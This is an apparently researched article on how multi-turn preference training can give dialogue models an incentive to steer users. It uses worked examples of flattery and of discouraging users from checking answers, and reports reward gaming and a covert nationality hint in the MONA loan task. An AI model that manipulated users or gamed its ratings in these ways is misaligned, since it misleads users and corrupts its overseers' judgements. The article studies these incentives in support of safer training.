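# Cross-turn incentives in multi-turn preference training of dialogue models

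## What is preference training, and what makes it short-sighted?

Companies train chat assistants partly on ratings. People, or AI models standing in for people, rate the assistant's replies, and training makes the kinds of reply that get high ratings more common. Each reply also changes the user a little. They may be better informed, more trusting, less careful or in a better mood when they judge the next one. A training method creates a cross-turn incentive when it rewards a reply for its effect on the ratings of later replies. Whether it does so depends largely on which ratings count towards which replies.

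The most common form of preference training credits each reply only with its own rating, so the model isn't rewarded for influencing the user now to get better ratings later. Some newer methods train on whole conversations and drop this restriction.

### From comparisons to a score

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce replies that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly or prefer to others. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two replies to the same message and asking which is better, and use these choices to build a reward model, which scores any reply. Finally, they train the language model to produce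 replies that score well.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write h for the history (everything in the conversation before the reply), A and B for two candidate replies, and r for the score. Then

P(rater prefers A to B, given h) = σ(r(h, A) − r(h, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss. If A leads by one point, raters should pick it about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points about 88%. Developers tune the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

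The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine which reply suits a given conversation better, but not whether one conversation is in a better state than another. This does no harm as long as training compares replies to the same history, but it matters when scores are added up over the turns of a conversation (a turn is one user message and the reply to it).

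Once developers have a reward model, they use it to score the language model's replies and train the language model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model as a clinical counsellor and another as a writer of short stories. At each of 200 steps, they had the model write 16 replies to each of 32 prompts, scored every reply, and subtracted the average score of its group of 16. The update then made replies above the average more probable and replies below it less probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

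### One reply on a fixed history

Developers usually treat the whole conversation history as the prompt and train only the next reply. According to Lambert, raters normally compare replies only at the last message of a conversation, though some projects collect a preference at every turn. Developers then commonly unroll the conversation, so a five-turn exchange becomes five separate training prompts. They also mask the earlier turns, so the rating of the fifth reply does not adjust the probabilities of the other four.

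The HelpSteer2 dataset, which Wang and colleagues built at Nvidia, shows how fixed such a history can be. They took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and about 29% of the finished samples had more than one turn. To avoid licensing problems, they kept only the users' messages and had an in-house model write new replies. The users' follow-ups in these samples therefore respond to ChatGPT answers that have been removed, and they stay the same whatever the in-house model wrote.

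In reinforcement learning terms, this is a one-step problem. Reinforcement learning generally deals with chains of decisions, where each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) defines the case where actions have no such effect as a contextual bandit, in which the agent observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. Lambert draws the same contrast between ordinary reinforcement learning and the language-model version, where the prompt comes from a dataset, the reply does not determine the next prompt, and there is usually only one step.

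A conversation has many steps when the user reacts to each reply. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer interactions, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish static settings, where the histories are a fixed collection, from interactive ones, where the next user message depends on both the history and the latest reply. In their interactive examples, a clarifying question brings out a constraint the user had not mentioned, and a tutor's hint changes what the student writes next. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) treats customer conversations this way, with the full history as the state and a reward that may come only when the customer's problem is solved or the customer buys something.

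The two objectives can be set side by side. One-reply training maximises the average of r(h, y), where the history h comes from a dataset and the model writes only the reply y. Training on a whole conversation of T turns, in its simplest form, maximises the average of r(h₁, y₁) + r(h₂, y₂) + … + r(h_T, y_T), where every history after the first contains the model's own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. (Many versions also shrink the later terms by a discount factor.)

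Training on one reply at a time is still common. Baldo and colleagues trained their counsellor to write the next reply to a patient in each of 10,000 conversation samples. The Chinese company StepFun preference-trained the speech model in its *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) using a reward model that compared one new response with a reference response under the same multi-turn history. It used a similar comparison for the live-conversation model in its *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a mixture of multi-turn dialogues and single prompts. Methods outside preference training also work this way. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) samples a group of outputs for a given history and rewards each by rules, such as checking a final answer. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) does train on live multi-turn exchanges, and presents this as a departure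 from most existing methods.

This evidence has gaps. StepFun does not state whether the earlier turns in its training dialogues came from stored conversations or from the model itself. More importantly, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex recent models have not published full details of their training. The evidence is enough to call one-reply training common, but not to establish how the companies behind the most widely used assistants handle conversations today.

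### Per-reply myopia and steering

A training objective has per-reply myopia if it credits each reply only with its own rating. Later replies may also be rated and trained on those ratings, but the ratings never make an earlier reply more or less likely.

Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with a probability exercise. The assistant could explain the method and show the student how to check the result, or explain it equally well and add that checking is a waste of time at this level. The student would rate the first reply 5 out of 5 and the second 4. Next the student asks about a harder exercise, and the assistant gets it wrong. A student who has learned to check finds the mistake and rates the answer 2, but one who has given up checking misses it and rates the answer 5.

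Under a myopic objective, the reply with the check wins, 5 to 4. If the developers instead credit the first reply with the sum of both ratings, the reply that discourages the student from checking wins, 9 to 7, even though nobody wrote anything about checking into the objective. This objective rewards the reply for making the student easier to please.

This is an example of steering, which means changing what the user later believes, feels, asks or approves of in a way that raises later reward. Steering can also be harmless. If the assistant had first asked which course the exercise came from, the student might have found the question mildly annoying and rated it 4, then received a second answer pitched at the right level and rated it 5. The total would also be 9. The subject is difficult in large part because the sum of the ratings does not distinguish a student who got better help from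 one who stopped noticing errors.

Myopia here is a property of the training objective, not of the model. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many examples of people trying to influence each other over long conversations. If the model picks up this habit, a myopic objective gives it no extra reward for the later payoff, but does not remove the habit either.

### Why anyone would want a short-sighted objective

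Long before chat assistants were in wide use, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for building systems that consider only how much their overseer would approve of the next action. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their outcomes. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win.

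Such an agent is attractive because it should fail more safely than a goal-directed one, which has a reason to hide a slight mistake in its goal and resist correction, since correction would get in the way of that goal. By contrast, if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and Hugh will probably notice. Christiano also discusses a version in which Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh types in afterwards. A clever Arthur would eventually work out that "approval" just means whatever Hugh enters, and a reward-maximising agent that understood this would try to control what Hugh enters. But Christiano expects that "Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because Arthur chooses each action only by the rating he predicts for it, and so gains nothing from influencing Hugh's future ratings.

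An approval-directed agent takes a good long-term action only if its overseer, Hugh, can see that it is good, so Christiano advises Hugh to give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences. In a related essay, *Act based agents*, Christiano calls it a fundamental drawback that such systems have only as much foresight as the user, and adds that this is in some sense why they are robust. The same holds for the student. A rater who understands the value of a clarifying question can reward it immediately, and the myopic objective will then encourage such questions. But if the rater sees only a delay, the question will get a lower rating, and the better answer that follows will not make up for it.

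Like Christiano's proposal, one-reply preference training counts only the judgement of the present action. It falls short of the proposal in two ways. First, the proposal uses the rating an overseer would give after long thought, whereas a reward model imitates choices that people made in limited time. Second, the proposed agent is built to choose the action with the highest rating, whereas a trained model has only been selected for high scores. Christiano warned in his essay that agents that maximise reported approval in test cases need not do so in general, though he later became more hopeful about this kind of training.

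Myopia also doesn't protect against manipulation that raises the immediate rating. The student might give a 5 to a reply that opens by admiring their talent for mathematics, and a myopic objective will reinforce the admiration like anything else that scores well. Christiano concedes the general point in *Abstract approval-direction*. The incentive to manipulate operates there only when someone shows an action to the human rater, but merely seeing an optimised action may distort the rater's judgement, and some safety researchers regard this as fatal to the idea. Lambert traces sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement with the user) to the human ratings themselves, and relays the researcher John Schulman's question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies.

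When Baldo and colleagues trained the counselling model only on immediate reward, as scored by a reward model, the share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward score kept rising, but the model's score on an outside benchmark of counselling conversations fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end of training. In the story-writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". This is reward gaming, which means raising the score without the improvement it was meant to measure, and it arose without replies having to affect any later turn.

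Even a perfectly myopic objective leaves some bad incentives in place, but it removes the reward for preparing the user for later turns. Developers have good reasons to give up myopia, because much of what makes an assistant useful over a long exchange, such as asking questions first or teaching before answering, helps only later. Baldo and colleagues also ran a version in which the model talked with a simulated user over several turns. Training can remain myopic even when the model's replies shape the conversation, as long as each reply receives only its own rating. It stops being myopic when earlier replies are also credited for later ratings. Training on whole conversations may then reward steering the user, because the objective counts how the user later reacts.

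## When does the rating of a later reply change an earlier one?

A preference-training algorithm needs a number for each reply it trains on, which sets how strongly to push the model towards or away from that reply. Cross-turn incentives depend on whether this number is calculated from the reply's own rating alone or also from the ratings of later replies.

### The policy gradient for a conversation

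As before, h_t is the history before the t-th of T replies, and y_t is the reply itself. Write r_t for its rating and π(y_t | h_t) for the probability that the model writes y_t after h_t. To raise the average total rating, the standard recipe (the policy gradient) moves the model's parameters in the direction

average over sampled conversations of Σ_t G_t · ∇ log π(y_t | h_t),

where G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T.

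The term ∇ log π(y_t | h_t) is the change in the parameters that makes this reply more probable after this history. G_t multiplies that term, and γ is the discount factor, from 0 to 1. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from this formula to train models in emotional-support conversations. They set γ to 0.95, so a rating ten turns later still counts for about 60% of its value.

The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the model's probabilities for its replies and the user's probabilities for their messages. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters then removes the user's terms, because those terms do not contain the parameters. The algorithm therefore needs no model of how people react to praise or bad news. It samples conversations that include users' reactions and reinforces the replies that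 came before high ratings. As a result, training can reward steering the user even if neither the developers nor the model has any theory of the user.

The derivation at first weights each reply by the rating of the whole conversation, including ratings from before that reply. These earlier ratings can be dropped, so G_t starts at r_t. They are constants once the history is fixed, and a constant pushes the model equally towards every possible next reply. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average. OpenAI's *Extra Material* contains a proof, and Stanford's *Policy Gradients* adds that dropping the past ratings makes the update less noisy without changing its average.

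Setting γ to 0 leaves the myopic update:

average over sampled conversations of Σ_t r_t · ∇ log π(y_t | h_t).

If the model writes its own histories, the myopic gradient is no longer the gradient of the conversation's total rating. Changing the first reply changes the second history, and so the second rating. The full gradient counts that effect, while the myopic one leaves it out and treats every history as if it came from outside. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for short-sighted training, proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while the myopic objective gives it no incentive to control any of them. In a conversation, the later states include whatever the user writes next.

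### A candid reply and a flattering one

Suppose a user shows the model a business plan. A candid first reply gets a rating of 0.6, and the next reply gets 0.5 because the user is a little deflated. A flattering first reply gets only 0.5 because it has less substance, but it puts the user in a generous mood, so the next reply gets 0.9.

Suppose a candid reply is rated 0.6 and the next reply 0.5, while a flattering reply is rated 0.5 and the next reply 0.9. Myopic training compares only the first ratings, so it prefers candour. With full credit for the later reply (γ = 1), the totals are 1.1 for candour and 1.4 for flattery, so training prefers flattery. The preference flips at γ = 0.25, where 0.6 + 0.5γ equals 0.5 + 0.9γ. This threshold is the 0.1 that flattery loses on the first turn divided by the 0.4 it gains on the next.

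The update shows the same reversal. If the model flatters with probability p, and a single parameter sets p through the σ function of the Bradley–Terry model, the average push on that parameter is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two values of G. With the same conversations and ratings, at p = 0.5, the myopic push is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025 and the full-credit push is 0.25 × (1.4 − 1.1) = +0.075.

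A discount factor of 0.95 is far above 0.25, and in a long conversation a much smaller effect on later ratings can make up for a lower first rating. Zhang and colleagues let their larger models talk for up to 30 turns. Over 30 turns at that discount factor, the 29 later ratings have a combined weight of about 14.7, so a first reply rated 0.1 lower breaks even if it raises each later rating by only 0.007. The objective favours even so small an effect, though training might well fail to distinguish it from sampling noise.

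Farquhar and colleagues also describe a cut-off, where the objective counts only a fixed number of upcoming rewards. A short horizon would not help with the business plan, because flattery raises the rating on the next turn. It would stop slower strategies, such as building up trust over ten turns, although Farquhar and colleagues note that rewards beyond the cut-off still have some influence. For example, if the objective counts rewards one turn ahead, the second reply is trained partly on the third rating. This changes how the model writes the second reply, and so changes the expected reward for the first.

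### Self-generated history is not the same as credit

People often describe training as "multi-turn" without saying which of two choices they mean. One is whether the history comes from a dataset or from the model's own earlier replies. The other is whether later ratings count towards earlier replies. The choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | Only the reply's own rating counts | Later ratings count too |
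|---|---|---|
| **Dataset history** | The usual one-reply training. Does not reward steering. | The model takes over a stored conversation at some point and continues it with a user to the end. Rewards steering from that point on. |
| **Self-generated history** | The model holds the whole conversation, and each reply trains on its own rating. Does not reward steering. | The model holds the whole conversation, and each reply trains on everything that follows. Rewards steering at every turn but the last. |

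All four are practical. In *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), Gao, Zhan and colleagues trained models in each of these ways, with a language model playing the user, to compare them with their own method, REFUEL. REFUEL combines self-generated history with credit for later reward.

The setup most easily mistaken for one with a steering incentive is one where the model generates its own conversation history but each reply is trained only on its own rating. In the business plan example, the model flatters the user, the user cheers up, and the second reply earns 0.9. That rating multiplies only the gradient of the second reply. The first reply still gets 0.5, compared with 0.6 for a candid one, so it becomes less likely. The model does train in conversations shaped by its own flattery, and it gets practice at answering cheerful users, but the second reply's rating doesn't affect the update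 to the first.

A model trained only on conversation histories written by another system will see different histories in use, where the earlier replies are its own. Gao and colleagues call this covariate shift. Developers can deal with it by letting the model write the earlier turns during training, which does not require crediting earlier replies for the ratings of later ones.

In a second set of experiments, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing datasets, so the user asked the same things whatever the model said. Crediting later reward to earlier replies under those conditions cannot teach a model to change what the user asks. This training can still favour an early reply that affects how the rest is judged, because the reward model scores the full conversation.

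An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to changing only how replies are credited. The model always wrote its own history with a simulated user, and the researchers blended two multipliers for each reply, one based on its immediate reward and the other on its discounted later return. Moving from immediate reward only to return only lengthened the average test conversation from about 26.9 turns to 32.3. Scores on two tests without long interactions barely changed. The average number of cases passed, out of 30, was 8.0 with immediate reward only, 9.0 with an even blend and 8.4 with return only.

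Zhang and colleagues take the longer conversations as a sign that the model had stopped giving replies that end a conversation too early, which is plausible for emotional support. But conversations grew longer in both passed and failed cases, and more turns give the model more chances to collect reward, so it may instead have learned to prolong conversations. The results still suggest that assigning credit across turns changes how a model conducts a conversation, at least when a language model plays the user.

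### What a shared history cancels

Suppose the model's second reply can be careful or sloppy. After flattery, the careful reply gets a rating of 0.95 and the sloppy one 0.85. After candour, they get 0.55 and 0.45. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.5. Each rating now has one part that comes from the user's mood, which is the same for any reply, and another that depends on the reply itself.

If training compares two replies to the same history, the user's mood cannot affect the result. The careful reply beats the sloppy one by 0.1 whether the user is flattered or deflated, because the 0.4 gained from flattery raises both ratings equally. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences between single replies as covering only local decisions on the same conversational path. Its own method, MTPO, compares whole conversations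 that share only their starting point. The flattering conversation then competes directly with the candid one, so the user's mood affects the result.

A reward model cannot learn the mood part from such comparisons because its scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. If developers add up those scores over a conversation, the total includes an amount for each history that no rater ever judged. That amount could make flattery look better or worse than it is. So if the reward model happens to score some kinds of history higher than others, the summed score can create an incentive to change the user even though nobody's preferences support doing so.

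Comparing two replies to the same history removes the effect of earlier turns but not of later ones. Suppose training samples a candid and a flattering reply to the user's opening message, lets the model continue both conversations to the end, and compares the final totals. Flattery still wins by 1.4 to 1.1. Gao and colleagues use this fact, showing that when two conversations branch from a common history, the difference between their final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in the final reward expected after each branching reply. Whether a method that compares replies to the same history is myopic therefore depends on whether the comparison stops at the reply or runs to the end of the conversation.

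### One score for every reply

Many systems take the simpler route of giving the whole conversation one score and applying it to every reply. They often do this by extending GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as Baldo and colleagues did with their counsellor. GRPO scores each output against the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. Members of a group share their whole history if each is a single reply, but only the opening message if each is a whole conversation. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the common practice for tool-using models as treating the entire exchange as one action with one reward, and *EIBench* (2026) describes the same practice for emotional dialogue.

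*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tool-using agents, splits the resulting push on any one reply into three parts: the reply's own contribution, the effect of earlier turns, and later chance events. With the numbers from the business plan, and all four conversations equally likely, the average total is 1.25. The second reply comes last, so later chance events don't affect its push, which divides as follows.

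| First reply | Second reply | Total | Push on both replies | Second reply's own part | Part inherited from the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Careful | 1.45 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Flattering | Sloppy | 1.35 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Candid | Careful | 1.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Candid | Sloppy | 1.05 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Training reinforces a sloppy reply that follows flattery and discourages a careful reply that follows candour. Li, Cao and colleagues warn of this kind of reversal, and note that the part of the rating difference inherited from earlier turns is zero when the compared replies share a history.

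The damage to the second reply is mostly noise. After flattery, careful and sloppy replies both get an extra +0.15, and adding the same amount to the score of every possible reply to one history cancels out on average, for the same reason that past ratings drop out of the policy gradient. With only a few conversations per prompt (Zhang and colleagues used four), the cancellation is rough, and the model may need many samples to learn that careful answers are better.

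The first reply has no such protection. Its push averages +0.15 for flattery and −0.15 for candour, because the first reply really did cause the higher total. With its own rating only, the pushes would have been −0.05 for flattery and +0.05 for candour. Giving one score to every reply therefore amounts to full credit with more noise, and with no discount if the score is a plain sum. This creates about the strongest incentive to steer available, though a developer may see it as a neutral way to avoid deciding how much credit each turn deserves.

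Using a single score for the whole conversation persists partly because the alternatives are hard to make work. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of training for research agents, describes a single score as simple and robust, though slow to pass credit back to important early steps. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models in conversations with simulated users and considered three main ways of assigning rewards: each turn's own reward, the same score for every turn, or the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. They left the first out of their main experiments because most turns earned nothing and training collapsed. In one of their tasks, the model has to guess what the user is thinking of, and a question that makes the winning guess possible by narrowing the options earns no reward of its own.

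Conversations diverge from the first turn, so two of them rarely share a history later on. Zhang and colleagues get around this by rewarding change. A judge model tracks how far the user is from feeling fully supported, and each reply is rewarded for how much it reduces that distance. They had found that rewarding the distance itself overrates a poor reply to a user who is already doing well. Rewarding change removes most of the effect of earlier turns on a reply's reward, but the reply still gets credit for later turns. When the rewards are summed without a discount, each reply is credited with the whole reduction in distance from its turn to the end of the conversation.

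### Ratings that already contain the future

The myopic formula protects against steering only if the rating r_t is a judgement of the reply itself. If r_t also depends on later events, those events can affect how the reply is trained even when γ is 0.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a paper on teaching models to ask useful questions, explicitly credits a question for what happens in later turns. Its reward adds a lookahead value to the information gained at once, because the immediate reward ignores what the question leads to. This is a sensible use of cross-turn credit. As Lang and colleagues argue, when a request is vague, a rater who sees only the next reply can hardly tell whether a direct answer or a question would serve the user better, because that depends on what the user says back. In one of their baselines, they continue the conversation from both candidate replies, compare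 how each one ended, and then train on single replies. Even with this single-reply training, a reply that led to a better ending by flattering the user would win.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one task, a model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a decision is then based on the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, which meant that passing it on could raise the reward. When a language model rated the rewriting on its own merits, myopic training produced decisions that did not depend on nationality. They then replaced this rating with the result of having a frozen model make the decision. The training was still myopic in form, but the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints.

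An overseer who expects a question to help can reward it immediately, as Christiano advised, and the model then gains only from effects that the overseer foresees and approves of. If the overseer instead waits to see what happens before rating the question, the model can also gain from effects that nobody foresaw.

*EIBench* rewards each turn by the change in a simulated user's emotional state, so a turn gets a higher reward when it leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. This favours influencing the user even when later ratings don't affect the reward for earlier replies, because the reward directly measures change in the user. That influence may be what the developers want for a distressed user, but a discount factor of zero doesn't determine whether it is safe.

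### Words within a reply, and habits across turns

A model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The rating of the finished reply multiplies every token's gradient, so the opening words get credit for what the closing words add to the rating. Lang and colleagues note that their multi-turn framework covers this case directly, with each token as an action and an environment that adds nothing between tokens. Even under per-reply myopia, a model can therefore learn to plan within a reply, for example by setting up an argument in its first sentence that improves the rating when the last sentence completes it.

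The user does not respond partway through a reply, so there is no later question or rating within that reply for its opening to change. The opening can still influence the rater, who reads the whole reply before judging it. Farquhar and colleagues treat a turn of dialogue as a natural unit for myopic training. They add that the unit should be too small for an agent to do unacceptable harm in a single step, which becomes a constraint if replies grow long or the model carries out many actions before the user sees anything.

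The other qualification concerns what the model learns rather than what the objective rewards. The model uses the same parameters for every reply, so a habit reinforced at turn five can also appear at turn one. Suppose that some users are frustrated late in conversations, and a compliment there is rated 0.7 where a plain answer is rated 0.6. Myopic training will reinforce compliments at those turns, which is correct by its own standard. The model may then start opening conversations with compliments too, and these will happen to raise the ratings of later replies. If the developers also train on first turns, the myopic objective discourages opening compliments, because flattery lowers the rating by 0.1 there. If they train only on the last reply of each conversation, as some one-reply methods do, nothing in training discourages them.

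Credit and generalisation can thus produce the same behaviour, so observing flattery does not show which one caused it. Changing the later rating would distinguish them. If flattered users began rating the second reply 0.3 instead of 0.9, flattery would total 0.8 against 1.1 for candour, and training with full credit would remove it. A habit that had spread from turn five would survive for as long as compliments were still rated highly at turn five. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. Myopic training removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives for multi-step strategies, but does not guarantee that the model has none, just as models trained only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs. Lowering the discount factor to 0 therefore removes the effect of credit, but not a habit that reached the first turn by another route, whether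 from late turns, from the human writing the model first learned from, or from repeated retraining on users it has already influenced.

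## Which multi-turn methods reward earlier replies for later approval?

The best-known methods for training on whole conversations all give earlier replies some credit for what happens later. They differ in how many later turns count and in what they treat as approval. In most published experiments, approval comes from a language model that judges the conversation or from checking the answer to a task. The user, usually another language model, rarely gives the rating, but what the user says next still affects it.

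The aim of rewarding replies for their later effects is older than chat assistants. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, criticised neural dialogue systems because they were usually optimised on single turns and so could not account for a conversation's long-term success. It applied reinforcement learning to simulated dialogues between two programs. According to Lang and colleagues, early work of this kind rewarded replies for being coherent and easy to answer. Rewarding a reply for being easy to answer rewards its effect on the next turn.

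### One verdict on the finished conversation

Two methods from 2024 score a conversation only after it ends. REFUEL, by Gao and colleagues, trains on pairs of conversations that share a beginning. The current model starts from a stored opening question and talks with a simulated user for up to five turns. The algorithm then picks one turn at random, returns to that point, and has the model write a different reply and continue to the end. Returning is easy with a language model, which only needs the first part of the conversation as a prompt, but it would not work with a person, who would remember the rest.

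A reward model scores each of the two finished conversations once, and no reply gets a rating of its own. Gao and colleagues chose this because, in their view, learned reward models give accurate feedback on whole conversations but not on single turns. Write y and y′ for the two replies at the branching point, h for the history they share, and R and R′ for the final scores. The training step fits the new model so that, as closely as possible,

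(1/η) · [ln(π_new(y | h) / π_old(y | h)) − ln(π_new(y′ | h) / π_old(y′ | h))] = R − R′,

where η sets the size of the step. The reply that led to the better ending becomes more likely relative to the other one, and a larger gap between the endings produces a larger change.

In the business plan example, flattery earned a total of 1.4 over two turns and candour earned 1.1. If the model starts by flattering half the time and η is 1, one step raises that share to 57.4%. A step that compared only the first ratings would lower it to 47.5%.

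Each pair trains only the reply at the branching point, which gets undiscounted credit for everything after it. The branching point is chosen at random, so many pairs together cover every turn. Giving every reply the same score can reinforce a sloppy answer because it happened to follow flattery. Branching avoids this problem, but the incentive to flatter remains.

Gao and colleagues prove that, if the fit is good, the trained model earns about as much reward as any strategy that training covers, meaning roughly any strategy whose conversations the model already produces often enough. This holds whether a strategy earns its reward by teaching users well or by steering them. Gao and colleagues add that methods of this family do not explore strategically. A model trained this way is therefore likely to strengthen ways of influencing users that it already shows occasionally, and unlikely to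 discover an elaborate new one.

MTPO, by Lang and colleagues, uses comparisons instead of scores. In each step the current model holds two complete conversations from the same opening. A preference model, which they trained beforehand on comparisons of whole conversations, estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other. To train individual replies, the method needs a value for each, which Lang and colleagues define as

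Q(h_t, y_t) is the average probability that the conversation continuing from reply y_t beats a fresh one by the current model, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

The average is over possible continuations of the conversation after y_t. The fresh conversation starts from the opening message, not from h_t, so a reply scores well only if it leads to a better conversation than the model typically produces, including conversations that went differently from the start.

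The update multiplies each reply's probability by e^(ηQ) and pulls the result back towards the reference model. Training uses self-play: the model competes against its own conversations, so its opponent improves along with it. Lang and colleagues prove that this converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a model whose conversations no other model's would beat more than half the time, once the penalty for drifting from the reference model is included.

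Self-play does not remove the incentive to flatter. If the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the totals from the business plan, the flattering conversation beats the candid one 57% of the time. If the model flatters in half its conversations, a flattering opening wins about 54% of comparisons and a candid one about 46%. As flattery spreads, the flattering opening's win rate falls towards 50%, because flattering conversations are then mostly compared with each other, but it stays above the candid opening's, which falls towards 43%.

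### The case against rating single replies

Lang and colleagues argue that collecting ratings mid-conversation can introduce "destructive biases", because a reply's quality depends on what follows it. The clarifying question discussed earlier is one of their examples.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about adding up ratings. A model that helps someone write an article might earn high ratings for the introduction and the conclusion separately, even though the two don't fit together. It might do better to ask first whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's engaging tone.

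The argument also covers less welcome behaviour. Lang and colleagues' other example is a seller who asks too high a price, which looks bad as a single message but, as part of a strategy, may help the seller get more. A rater who judged each message on its own would mark the seller down, which would protect the buyer.

Lang and colleagues built Education Dialogue to test their case. In it, a teacher model instructs a student model on topics such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student prefers a way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on activities, and may become anxious, rude or disengaged if the teacher insists on another. The teacher does not know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations. Lang and colleagues trained a small model for each role on these conversations, then improved the teacher with reinforcement learning.

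They compared MTPO with two ways of training on single replies. In one, Gemini read the conversation so far and predicted which of two candidate replies would lead to the better interaction. In the other, described earlier, Gemini compared finished, simulated continuations of both candidates. MTPO's best variant won 65% of comparisons against training on Gemini's predictions, 63% against training on the simulated continuations, and 59% against a method that trained on whole conversations with an ordinary reward model. With a larger teacher model and Gemini Ultra as the judge, it beat training on Gemini's predictions more than 90% of the time.

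Both single-reply versions took later effects into account, so this experiment does not compare training with and without foresight. Lang and colleagues suggest that the single-reply versions still fell short because a judge finds it hard to predict how one reply will affect a whole conversation, and because an estimate made by continuing the conversation becomes outdated as the model changes during training. But Gemini's predictions worked about as well as the simulated continuations (51.5% to 48.5% head to head), and training on them produced a teacher that beat the starting model 84% of the time. This fits Christiano's advice to reward an action immediately if it is good in the long term.

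The judge's instructions describe a good interaction by elements other than whether the student understood the topic, such as clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who feel comfortable asking questions and challenging ideas. Part of the verdict therefore depends on how the student behaves, which gives the teacher a direct incentive to change that behaviour. This is largely desirable in a classroom. But Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences used in training, so the win rates measure how well the teacher matches Gemini's judgement, not how much a student learns.

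### How much does the credit itself add?

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, in several ways, varying the source of the conversation history separately from the choice of which replies to train. GPT-4 compared the trained models with the original on 500 five-turn test conversations, with a larger Llama model playing the user. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. These are the average win rates for REFUEL and for versions of REBEL, the single-turn method it extends.

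| | Trains only the last reply | Trains a reply at any turn, crediting it with the final score |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset history** | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| **Self-generated history** | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

The simplest method, which uses stored histories and answers, reached only 46.7%, so it made the model worse. REFUEL scored 9.9 points higher. Letting the model write its own histories and answers, which creates no incentive to steer, accounted for 7.5 of those points, and crediting earlier replies for the final score added the other 2.4.

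Even those 2.4 points may not all come from credit for later approval. The last-reply versions train only the final message of each conversation, while REFUEL trains messages throughout, so some of the gain could come from training on more kinds of turn. With 500 conversations, chance also moves the win rate at any one turn by about two points. The direction is fairly consistent, though. On dataset histories, switching from training only the last reply to training any turn with credit added 2.7 points for REBEL, 1.1 for DPO and 5.9 for RLOO.

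Last-reply training on dataset histories had the highest first-turn win rate, 60.0%, but fell to 48.4% by the fifth turn. REFUEL rose from 55.2% to 58.6% and overtook the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-it at the fourth and fifth turns, although the larger model kept a higher average. An objective that gives up some approval now for more later would produce this pattern, whether the later gain came from good preparation or from steering, but so would practice at late turns alone.

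In the second setting, where the user's questions stay the same whatever the model says, REFUEL still beat last-reply training on self-generated histories, by 82.8% to 80.2% on a dataset from Anthropic and by 79.6% to 73.4% on UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Some of the benefit of training on whole conversations therefore does not depend on influencing the user, since a model can still learn to write early answers that its later answers build on.

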